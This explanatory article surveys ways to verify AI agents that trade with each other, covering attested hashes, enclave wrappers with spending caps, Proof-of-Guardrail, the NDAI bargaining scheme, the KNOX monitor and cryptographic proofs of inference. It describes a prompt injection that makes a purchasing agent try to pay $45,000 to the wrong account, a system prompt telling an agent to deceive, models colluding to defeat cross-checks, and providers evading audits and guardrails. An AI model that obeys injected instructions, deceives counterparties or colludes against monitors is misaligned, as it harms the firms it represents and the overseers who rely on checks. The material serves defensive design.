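Kundu and colleagues describe it with a number $b$, the probability that the other agent would switch along with you. If both are cooperating and you consider defecting, then with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 you would expect

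$$b \cdot 1 + (1-b) \cdot 5 = 5 - 4b,$$

which is no better than 3 if $b$ is at least 1/2.

They also told each of nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Without this information, every model but the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, and never cooperated at 100%.

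The Gemini and Claude models still responded to the similarity score when Kundu and colleagues told them it came from random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted it, but even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the meaningless score was 100%. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by presenting a matching weights hash as proof that the two agents think alike. Kundu and colleagues mention other research in which models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other agent to reach the same conclusion, not on whether it was the same model. Expected agreement is the better test, because $b$ is about conduct.

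Cooperation between similar models isn't always welcome. Duclaux and colleagues point out that developers use some models to check others, and that the checks fail if the models collude. They extend program equilibrium to players with only partial information about each other, such as that both belong to the same model family. When formal programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma in their experiments, the programs cooperated more if they had more information about their opponents. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers should control how much such models can learn about one another. An attested hash is one thing a model could learn about another.

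### Two suppliers with the same weights

Suppose the buyer accepts any agent whose weights match those of an audited model. Two suppliers use that model with different objectives, similar to two of those Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave Kimi K2.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of weights | Matches | Matches |
| System prompt | Earn as much as you can, without deceiving or exploiting anyone | Earn as much as you can, and deceive where it helps |
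| Result of the buyer's check | Pass | Pass |
| Move | Cooperates | Defects |
| Buyer's payoff | 3 | 0 |
| Supplier's payoff | 3 | 5 |

The table is simplified, and the deceptive agents in the experiment gained less than it shows. But it illustrates why checking only the weights undermines the equilibrium. Tennenholtz's proof depends on each player noticing when the other changes its program, but Supplier A can switch to Supplier B's prompt without changing its weights. The buyer sees the same hash and still cooperates, so A's payoff rises from 3 to 5, and every supplier has the same incentive.

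In Duclaux and colleagues' terms, each player's program receives a belief about the opponent's program. If every supplier has the same weights, a hash of them gives the buyer the same belief whatever prompt a supplier has written. They show that when the information is the same for every program, the players are effectively back in the original game, which for the buyer and the supplier is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where both defect.

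The buyer should therefore ask for a value that also covers the rest of the agent's configuration:

$$D = H(h_{\text{weights}},\ h_{\text{prompt}},\ h_{\text{tools}},\ \text{sampling settings})$$

Supplier B's hash would then differ from A's. The buyer has to read the prompt behind the hash, or rely on someone who has, and the supplier may object that its prompt contains its lowest acceptable price. The supplier could publish and attest a template with a blank for the price, which the measured program would fill in without revealing the figure. The program should accept only a number, because a supplier that could enter any text could add "and deceive where it helps" after the price.

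## Attesting a small program around the model

A measured program that accepts only a number in the price field protects the buyer even if the supplier's model is unpredictable. Builders can apply the same idea to the model's other outputs. A *wrapper* is an ordinary program that sits between a model and the outside world and carries out only the proposals its rules allow. A counterpart can read the wrapper, match it to the measurement and rely on its rules, whatever the weights contain. The Airlock in the travel example is a wrapper that two parties share.

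### A purchasing agent with a guarded wallet

Suppose the manufacturer needs 1,000 valves, which normally cost $14 each. Its agent's language model negotiates by message but can't pay. To buy something, the model has to fill in a form with the item, quantity, price, supplier and delivery date. A wrapper of a few hundred lines, running in an enclave, then takes over.

1. It rejects the form if a field is missing or holds the wrong kind of value.
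2. It compares the price with a cap of $20,000 per order and $50,000 per day. The daily total includes spending by any other agent that has taken over part of the job.
3. It runs the usual checks on the supplier's quote and confirms that the key in the quote signed the offer.
4. It signs a payment to the account named in the offer, using an encumbered key that never leaves the enclave.

If a check fails or the wrapper can't complete it, the payment doesn't go through. Recent designs use similar rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) counts spending across every agent in a chain of delegation and refuses any action whose authority is unclear. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) checks a list of permitted tools and a maximum number of signatures without input from the model.

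The supplier benefits too, because it can see from the code that the manufacturer's staff can't move the money between accepting an offer and paying for it. The spending limits hold even if the model runs on another company's server, although that company can then read whatever the wrapper sends to the model. The wrapper can also keep the cap out of the model's prompt so that the model can't leak the exact figure.

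Suppose a dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a message telling the model to pay $45,000 to a different account. The model obeys and fills in the form, but the wrapper rejects the payment because the amount is over the cap and the account isn't the one in the signed offer. The supplier then persuades the model to accept $19.50 a valve. The $19,500 total is under the cap, so the wrapper pays, and the manufacturer loses $5,500. A rule against paying more than 10% above a reference price of $14 would reduce that loss to $1,400, but somebody has to supply the reference price and keep it current. Neither rule would stop the payment if the valves were the wrong grade for the manufacturer's pipes.

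Caps also stop some purchases that the operator would have wanted. In experiments with agents that pay for online services, *APEX* (2026) found that a spending policy cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the policy blocked those that would have gone over budget.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A wrapper can screen text as well as payments. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues published Proof-of-Guardrail, the system behind the tampering tests on Nitro Enclaves. It is for people who use a stranger's chatbot. The developer says that a *guardrail*, a program that screens the model's inputs and outputs, checks every reply. Users can't see the server, so they can't check this, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's prompts.

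The measured image contains the guardrail and its settings, a Linux kernel, Node.js, Python and a start-up script. The script isolates the network and starts a local server, the agent's only route to a language model. Every input, tool call and reply passes through that server, where the guardrail checks it. The developer's agent, built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, enters the enclave later as a secret input and is not measured, so it stays private and the developer can change it freely.

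The wrapper puts a hash of each input and reply in the quote, so a user who checks the quote knows that the reply came through the guardrail. In the version that Jin and colleagues demonstrated on Telegram, the agent requests the quote itself and the hash leaves out the input. A dishonest developer could presumably present a genuine "yes, that is safe" from one conversation as the answer to a different question.

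Replies and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104 (about $138 instead of $7.50 over 30 days), mainly because the whole image has to fit in memory. Jin and colleagues argue that developers in markets with little trust may find the extra cost worthwhile.

The guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, missed 46% of the unsafe examples. Loki, a fact-checking tool, missed 19% of the false statements. Each missed example would still come with a valid proof. Llama Guard also ran on OpenRouter, outside the enclave, so users had to trust that service, as TEE_HEE's followers did.

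They mainly warn about malicious developers, who can run a private copy of the public guardrail and search for harmful text that passes. Their example is a financial news agent that gives false advice along with a valid proof. The private agent might also bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave, so they suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, not executable code. They write that the proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety" and advise users to insist on guardrails that researchers have tested widely.

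Publishing an exact rule like the purchasing agent's cap carries little risk, because a supplier that knows about the $20,000 limit still can't get $20,001 out of the wrapper. Publishing a statistical filter such as a classifier is riskier, because a developer who knows how it works can look for its blind spots.

### Bargaining over a secret invention

The best-developed economic argument for enclosing agents in TEEs concerns the *hold-up problem* between an inventor and an investor. The investor won't pay without seeing the invention, but can copy it after seeing it. A confidentiality agreement helps only if the inventor can detect the copying and prove it in court. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the problem and a solution that uses TEEs.

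Let $\omega$ be the invention's value with the investor's backing, and $\alpha\omega$ what the inventor could earn from it without the investor. Once the inventor discloses anything, the investor does better by taking it than by paying for it. The inventor foresees this and discloses nothing, earning $\alpha\omega$ and leaving the investor with nothing.

In the proposed solution, each side sends an agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, the investor's agent assesses it, and they bargain. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything. The investor can no longer take the invention without paying, so the inventor has no reason to hold back. If the two sides split the gain from the deal equally, the price is

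$$P = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\omega.$$

An invention worth $10 million with backing and $4 million without it would sell for $7 million, leaving each side $3 million better off than with no deal. The only code both sides have to trust is the short program that decides what leaves the enclave.

**Secrets too valuable for the hardware.** An invention can be valuable enough to make breaking the enclave worthwhile. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret among enclaves run by different companies, so that $k$ of them would have to collude to recover it. Let $p_k$ be the probability that somebody detects the collusion and $C$ the penalty for each company. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

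$$(1-p_k)\,\frac{\omega}{k} \le p_k\,C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \omega \le \frac{k\,p_k}{1-p_k}\,C.$$

In their rough estimate, three of five companies must collude, the chance of detection is about 4.4%, and each company would lose a confidential computing business worth $7.5 billion if caught. The hardware can then protect an invention worth up to about $1 billion. If a more valuable invention can be divided, the inventor discloses only as much as the hardware can protect, and both sides still do better than with no disclosure.

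The estimate depends mostly on $C$. If the colluders were small server operators with $1 million each to lose, the formula would give a limit of about $138,000. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware may fail and recommend additional evidence that a cloud company holds the machines.

**Agents that make mistakes.** They also let the investor's agent misjudge the price at random. The inventor's agent refuses offers that are too low, and a budget cap limits the payment when an offer is too high. Suppose an invention is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $10 million, and the inventor's share is 60%. Without a cap, the investor's expected gain disappears once errors can reach $4 million in either direction. With a $6 million cap, it lasts until errors can reach $6 million.

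This shows that using the agents beats having no deal, but half of the deals still fail because every underpayment is refused. The result also depends on the errors being random. An inventor's agent that could manipulate the investor's agent would push it to the cap every time. The investor would then lose money, paying $6 million for inventions worth $5 million on average.

**Agents that don't trust the enclave.** An inventor's agent also has to be willing to disclose the invention. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten language models the role of seller and simulated the attestation results. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the invention each reply disclosed.

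| What the seller's model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It is in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in a TEE, and attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in a TEE, but attestation failed | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less after a failed check. After a passed check, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71%. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in such an enclave formed fewer and weaker alliances. Builders should therefore let the wrapper check the quote and release a prepared document when the check passes, instead of asking a model to weigh the evidence.

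EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* (2026) describes a simpler working demonstration, Molt Negotiation, in which agents keep their strategies sealed in enclaves and exchange only offers. When they agree, an escrow contract settles the payment.

### Which conduct a rule can capture

A wrapper works if its builder can describe good conduct as a rule about actions. Such rules can cover only some of the purchasing agent's duties.

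| What the manufacturer wants | A rule the wrapper can enforce | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No ruinous spending | A cap per order and per day | Many small, bad purchases |
| No payments to impostors | Pay only the account in an attested offer | A poor supplier with a valid quote |
| A fair price | At most 10% above a reference price | The wrong grade of valve at the right price |
| A secret budget | Send only numerical offers, with no free text | Hints in the pattern of offers |
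| Honest advice on what to buy | None | Confident, wrong advice |

The row on the secret budget shows that a message can reveal a secret without stating it. A filter could stop the model from sending the figure "20,000", but not from writing that the firm "could stretch to a little under twice last year's order". The wrapper could ban free text, but then the agent could not discuss delivery problems or unusual specifications.

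Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each stated requirement for three kinds of agent. It could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for a customer service agent, 17 of 18 for a car's voice assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant, or 74% overall. Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable ones. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated those violations without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

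The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Builders can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that a program can enforce. For example, it takes judgement to apply the rule that an agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could instead block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this would fail many customers who had asked in other words.

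Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, tested exact rules and a model's judgement in the same system, which lets regulators monitor agents inside a TEE. Before an agent reads anything from outside, a planning model lists the tool calls the task needs, and a measured monitor then blocks any call that differs from the list. This check made no errors in the tests. For privacy law, where the same disclosure may be legal to an insurer and illegal to an advertiser, the monitor used a language model to judge disclosures. Depending on which model ran the agent, it blocked 81.8% to 100% of violations and allowed 90% to 96% of lawful disclosures.

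The exact rules did well partly because the tasks were predictable and the tools returned placeholder answers. A negotiation is harder to plan because the right next step depends on the other side's reply. A list of permitted actions will then either block useful steps that nobody foresaw or be broad enough to allow harmful ones.

Actions can also bypass the monitor, for example when a tool the agent is allowed to use opens a network connection while it runs. In a test with 100 cases, KNOX's monitor alone stopped 74% of unauthorised operations, and restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. The quote doesn't directly prove that those restrictions were in place, and Duddu and colleagues leave that proof for future work. A buyer's engineers therefore have to read the short file of rules and also check that the agent has no other way to act.

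For duties that need judgement, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends confidence thresholds, signed logs and referral to a person. An attested wrapper can guarantee that an order above $10,000 goes to a named employee, but not that the employee will notice if the order lists the wrong grade of valve.

### How much agent trade rules could cover

The 74% figure isn't an estimate for trade. Hong and colleagues counted requirements without weighting them by the harm each prevents, and a language model wrote the medical ones. They also found that 85% of 80 safety benchmarks for agents contain no requirement precise enough to verify, so most existing tests can't be used to find where rules would work.

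*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. About 45% of downloads were for tools with open-ended access, such as control of a web browser. These are difficult for a wrapper because a browser tool may report only a click at some position on the screen, whereas a payment tool reports an amount and a recipient. The figures are only a rough guide to the problem, since software tools made up about 90% of downloads, and a download doesn't show that an agent used the tool or bought anything with it.

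Better evidence would come from records of real deals that went wrong. Researchers would need the operator's instructions, the agent's messages and actions, and the amount lost. One group could write rules from the instructions without knowing the outcomes, and another could replay the records and calculate what share of the losses, in dollars, the rules would have prevented. They would also have to replay successful deals to see how many the rules would have blocked.

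A study of disputes alone would miss deals in which the operator never learned that its agent had bargained badly. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests bargaining agents on synthetic cases and checks whether they meet their duties to the people they represent, without using a language model as judge. It finds that reaching an agreement doesn't show that the agent represented its side faithfully. A study of real trade would therefore need a random sample of completed deals as well as the disputed ones, and an expert in the goods to judge whether the price and terms were reasonable.

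## Cryptographic proofs of inference compared with hardware

The purchasing agent's wrapper, like every design before it, fails if somebody can forge a quote. The supplier could instead send a mathematical proof of what its model computed. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give the main argument for this route, which is that the guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions rather than trust in a chip vendor, and anyone can check the proof. The supplier could run its model on any hardware, and neither a $159 circuit board nor a government order to Intel would help it produce a false proof.

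A *proof of inference* is evidence that a given model produced a given output, and a verifier can check the evidence without trusted hardware. A *zero-knowledge* proof also lets the supplier keep its weights secret.

### From a reply to a proof

1. The supplier commits to its weights. It arranges them in a tree of hashes and publishes the top of the tree. This fixes every weight, as a file hash would, but the supplier can later prove facts about the weights without sending them.
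2. It runs the model on the buyer's message and records every intermediate value. It then writes the computation as equations between these numbers and commits to the recorded values too.
3. It proves that all the equations hold.
4. The buyer checks the proof against the commitment, the message and the reply. This takes seconds and needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

The third step relies on a method called *sumcheck*. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a long sum. Sumcheck lets the supplier prove a sum without the buyer adding it up. Suppose the terms are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The supplier writes them as the values of one formula,

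$$f(x,y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and claims that they add up to 17.

The supplier first sums $f(x,y)$ over $y$ and sends the line $g(x) = 5 + 7x$. The buyer checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 12 = 17$, then picks a random value, say $x = 10$, which gives $g(10) = 75$. The supplier replies with $h(y) = f(10,y) = 32 + 11y$. The buyer checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 32 + 43 = 75$ and picks another random value, say $y = 4$. Finally, the supplier proves from its commitment that $f(10,4) = 76$.

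If the supplier claimed a total of 18, it would have to send a line other than $5 + 7x$. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random $x$ almost always reveals the false claim. Real systems pick $x$ from a very large range, about $10^{37}$ values in one recent design. A sum of a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. The supplier has to go through all the remaining terms in each round, which is why proving takes so much more computation than checking.

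In practice, the supplier derives the random values from a hash of its own earlier messages, so the proof is a single file that an arbitrator can check months later.

Some steps, such as the exponentials a model uses to weigh words, aren't sums or products. For these, cryptographers use a *lookup*, in which the prover and checker agree on a table of correct inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

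### Why rounding and attention are expensive

A processor rounds numbers as part of its ordinary arithmetic, but a proof needs separate evidence for every rounding. Take 1,000 divided by 16, which is 62.5 and rounds to 63. The supplier has to show that

$$1000 + 8 = 16q + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 16,$$

which only $q = 63$ and $r = 0$ satisfy. Without the limit on $r$, it could claim $q = 62$ and $r = 16$. Every rounding therefore adds numbers to commit to and at least one lookup.

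The equations also hold only up to multiples of a prime number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because computers handle small numbers quickly. A cheating prover could let a value grow past the prime and wrap round to an acceptable one, so the proof must also ensure that every value stays in range.

Attention in a language model compares each token with itself and every earlier token. For $n$ tokens that means $n(n+1)/2$ scores, or about 8.4 million for 4,096 tokens and 134 million for 16,384. Qwen2.5-32B, the 32-billion-parameter model that Solberg tested, has 64 layers with 40 attention heads each, and every head computes this many scores. Each score adds a committed value and a lookup to the proof. Proving one sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, while proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens in a single proof took 253 seconds.

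Because floating-point results can vary between machines, a prover also needs an integer version of the model in which every rounding has one correct answer. This version behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg's integer version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions and predicted text somewhat less well, though the integer versions of two newer models stayed within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The supplier also has to serve the integer version, or the proof won't match the reply. A buyer that relies on an auditor's report should check that the auditor tested that version.

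*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving ordinary floating-point serving, including replies that depend on a hidden system prompt. The project is at an early stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that the proof hides secret data is still incomplete.

### Proving times from 2024 to late 2026

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. The company Attestable claimed a far higher speed in August 2026, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable's post didn't include the proof system or its memory requirements, so outsiders couldn't assess the claim.

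Anthropic published FlashProve with its code in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve ran on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them per token. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment serves about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model.

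| System and date | Model | Proving speed on one GPU | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens a second | Under 200 kB | About 2 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| Attestable (August 2026, company's claim) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | Not given | Company describes it as zero-knowledge |
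| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 tokens a second | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds | No |

The speeds count the tokens the model read as well as those it wrote, and FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together. FlashProve's main benchmark proved one generated token per request, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An optional check covers every token of a reply at about the same speed, but accepts tokens that weren't the model's first choice. None of 192 replies from the ordinary floating-point model matched the integer version's first choice at every token. FlashProve also stops at 1,024 tokens, which is too short for most negotiations.

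Solberg's system handles longer texts and checks the random sampling and the end of the reply. But a client who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could reconstruct the model's weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

Proofs can also fail because of bugs. Solberg calculates that a cheater has about one chance in $10^{31}$ of getting a false statement past the protocol, but that figure assumes the software follows the protocol. Anthropic warns that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code may not match one another. A software bug is easier to fix than a flaw in a chip, since everyone can download a new checker, but old proofs would be suspect.

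### The cost beside that of confidential GPUs

Anthropic found that FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times the compute of his own serving software, and about 90 times that of a faster standard package.

Confidential mode reduces throughput by a few per cent when it works well. On NVIDIA's H100, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found a loss of about 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured losses of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 in June 2026, but 30% to 40% with untuned standard software. Its authors work for a company with a commercial interest in the technology, so a buyer should treat 1% to 3% as a best case.

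Confidential mode slows some workloads more. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues had one H100 switch between several models. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because the protected GPU has to decrypt each model as it loads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a larger model could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

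At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 0.13 cents to run and 6.4 cents to prove in Solberg's system. A negotiation with 30 such messages would cost $1.92 to prove, which hardly matters on a $14,000 order for valves. Each message takes a GPU about a minute and a half to prove, and that delay matters more for an agent that closes one deal a minute. The manufacturer's wrapper could let the agents talk at full speed while it holds the payment until the proofs arrive.

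### Checks that cost less

An auditor who has the weights and the full input can rerun the model and compare the results. In blockchain versions, a provider posts its result, and anyone who disagrees can start a dispute that narrows down to the first step where the two sides differ. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that this normally requires identical results from every honest machine, which floating-point arithmetic doesn't guarantee. *TAO* (2025) therefore measures how much each kind of operation normally varies between machines and accepts results within that range, though a dishonest provider can still make changes small enough to fall inside it. Xia and colleagues add that such schemes need at least one honest provider among several.

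**Activation fingerprints.** While a model runs, the provider can record a compact summary of its *activations*, the intermediate values inside the network. An auditor with the weights processes the same text and checks that its own activations are close enough to those in the summary. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 1,000-token reply needs about 8 kB. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

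These results cover the changes that the researchers tried. A fingerprint shows that the model processed a text but not that the model generated it. The supplier could write a reply by hand, run the genuine model over it, and present matching activations. This costs as much as honest processing, so the fingerprint removes the financial incentive to use a cheaper model but doesn't stop a supplier who wants to control what the agent says.

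*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to train a model on computers owned by strangers. Its validators also check the choice of words separately, and they can check batches at random and penalise bad ones. Suppose a provider gains $g$ from each dishonest batch, the validators check a share $a$ of batches, and the penalty is $B$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$aB > (1-a)\,g.$$

If $g$ is 10 cents and 1% of batches are checked, a $10 penalty is enough to deter cheating. At the same checking rate, that penalty would not deter a supplier who stood to gain $5,500 from one false reply.

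*DiFR* (2025) proposes a statistical test of how the output words were chosen. The provider agrees to a full specification, including the weights, precision, sampling settings and random seed. The auditor reruns the model on the same text and checks whether numerical noise alone could explain any differences. With a fixed seed, nearly every word has one expected value, so a handwritten reply should stand out. A dishonest provider could still steer the reply at the few points where two words are almost tied, because noise could have led to either one.

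A provider can commit to every activation in the network and then reveal only those along a random path of neurons. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds on the same 7-billion-parameter model that took zkLLM 388 seconds, and checking took 12 milliseconds. The proof was much larger, at 3.4 MB. A provider that altered only a few neurons might escape detection, because the random path could miss them.

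**Checking the multiplications.** *Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with Meta's model but is a separate project, lets a client delegate a model's matrix multiplications and check the answers. In outline, the client picks a secret random vector $r$ and computes $s = r^{\top}W$ once from the public weights $W$. When the server later claims that $Wx = y$, the client checks that

$$r \cdot y = s \cdot x.$$

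For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, this check takes 10,000 multiplications instead of 25 million. A server that doesn't know $r$ has almost no chance of finding a wrong $y$ that passes. For Llama 4, whose weights take about 400 GB, the client stored 3.3 GB and the server did no extra work. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, also hide the client's data and need only 179 MB of storage for a 70-billion-parameter model.

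Both methods suit a supplier that rents GPUs from a stranger, but not a buyer checking its supplier. The client has to hold the input, and the supplier's input includes private instructions that the buyer doesn't have.

Someone without the weights can test a service through its interface by comparing its answers with answers known to come from the claimed model, a method that *Model Equality Testing* (2024) formalised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models and found several whose answers differed statistically from the official ones. It set the false alarm rate at 5%, so a manufacturer that used the same rate to test 200 honest suppliers once each would wrongly accuse about 10.

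*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists ways a provider can evade tests of which model it is running, including substituting a cheaper model at random. If a service does this for 5% of requests, an auditor who sends 20 queries has a 36% chance of never reaching the substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this by estimating the share of requests the substitute handled. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes another method, fine-tuning a weak model to pass as a strong one. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) reports that the questions most sensitive to a change of model are also the easiest to recognise as tests. A provider could answer those with the genuine model and everything else with another.

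### What each method establishes

| Claim | Proof of inference | Quote from an enclave with a confidential GPU | Re-execution or activation fingerprints | Tests through the interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights ran | Yes, for the integer version of the model | Yes, if the measured program hashes the weights and the chip is sound | Statistically, to an auditor with the weights | Weak evidence, for the sampled answers only |
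| Nobody altered the input | Yes, if the checker knows the whole input | Yes, if the program records a hash of the input | Yes, if the auditor has the whole input | No |
| The host can't read the input | No | Yes, while the chip is sound | No | No |
| Only the program controls a key | No | Yes, while the chip is sound | No | No |
| No other copy acts differently | No | No, but other copies can't use a key that never leaves the enclave | No | No |

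The third row matters most to a buyer that wants to disclose its budget. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the buyer, but it doesn't hide the buyer's message from the supplier, whose computer has to read it. The supplier could prove that the agreed model produced the reply and still use the budget against the buyer.

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that particular weights and a particular input give a particular output. This remains true whoever else knows the agent's key, so the proof can't establish that the agent alone controls it. An operator who shares the agent's bank login could still take the money after sending a valid proof.

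A proof covers one run of a model and does not show what the supplier's other copies are doing. The supplier could run the agreed model for this buyer and a different one for the next, and every proof would still be valid. It could also generate 50 replies with different random seeds and prove only the one it liked best. Solberg's design limits this by deriving the seed from a number the buyer chooses, but the supplier can still refuse to answer and wait for a number that gives a reply it prefers.

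A proof can replace an encumbered key when the system that carries out the action checks proofs itself. For example, both firms could place their stakes in a smart contract that releases money only on a valid proof that the agreed model, given the agreed input, approved the payment. Nobody would hold a key that could move the money otherwise. This works only if the contract controls everything at stake, and checking an 18.8 MB proof on a blockchain would be expensive. Anyone with the right password can use a bank or Twitter account, so the agent needs an enclave there to keep the password from its operator.

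Enclaves provide that control only while nobody can extract their keys. Cryptographic proofs avoid this weakness because they don't rely on a hardware secret that an attacker could steal and use to forge more proofs.

### Combining proofs with hardware

The two methods cover different risks, so a buyer could ask for both. Suppose one attestation quote in ten is false, and one proof in a hundred is false because of a software bug. If these failures are independent, the chance that the supplier can lie about which model replied is one in a thousand. The chance that the supplier can read the buyer's budget is still one in ten, because only the enclave keeps the budget secret.

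Cost is the main obstacle to cryptographic proofs, and proving only a sample of replies reduces it. A supplier could run every reply in an enclave at 3% extra cost and prove a random 1% of them at 90 times the cost of inference, for a total of about 1.9 times the cost of unprotected inference. A supplier that falsified 100 replies would have a 63% chance of being caught. The supplier has to commit to each reply and its input before it learns which ones the buyer will select. Otherwise, it could falsify only the replies that won't be checked.

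A small enclave could also check a large model that runs elsewhere. If TEE_HEE had used an open-weight model and run *Maverick*'s client in its enclave, it could have verified each multiplication instead of trusting OpenRouter, without needing a confidential GPU. But a break-in to the enclave would reveal the secret vector $r$, and the server could then pass off false answers.

Anthropic has worked on both approaches. It presents confidential inference as a way to protect model weights from theft and to show that user data stays private, and FlashProve mainly as a tool for outsiders. An evaluator could use FlashProve to confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets, or a company could use it to detect tampering with a server. At *AViD Workshop 2026*, an event on verifying AI development, researchers discussed confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation together.

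Of the two approaches, large vendors sell only the hardware one. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey of governance tools, found that none of the four vendors it studied offered proofs of inference. It rated the technique as needing more research because overheads were "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability". FlashProve has since shown that a prover can handle a 400-billion-parameter model, with an overhead of just under two orders of magnitude. But Anthropic describes FlashProve's code as an unmaintained research project and has announced no plans to use it in its services.

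Proofs may be most useful between parties who don't trust the same chip maker. The American buyer and the Chinese supplier could each check a proof without relying on Intel or on the other's government. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that proofs could also help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". A regulator could confirm that an approved model wrote a given reply, but couldn't tell from the proof whether the developer was running an unapproved one elsewhere.
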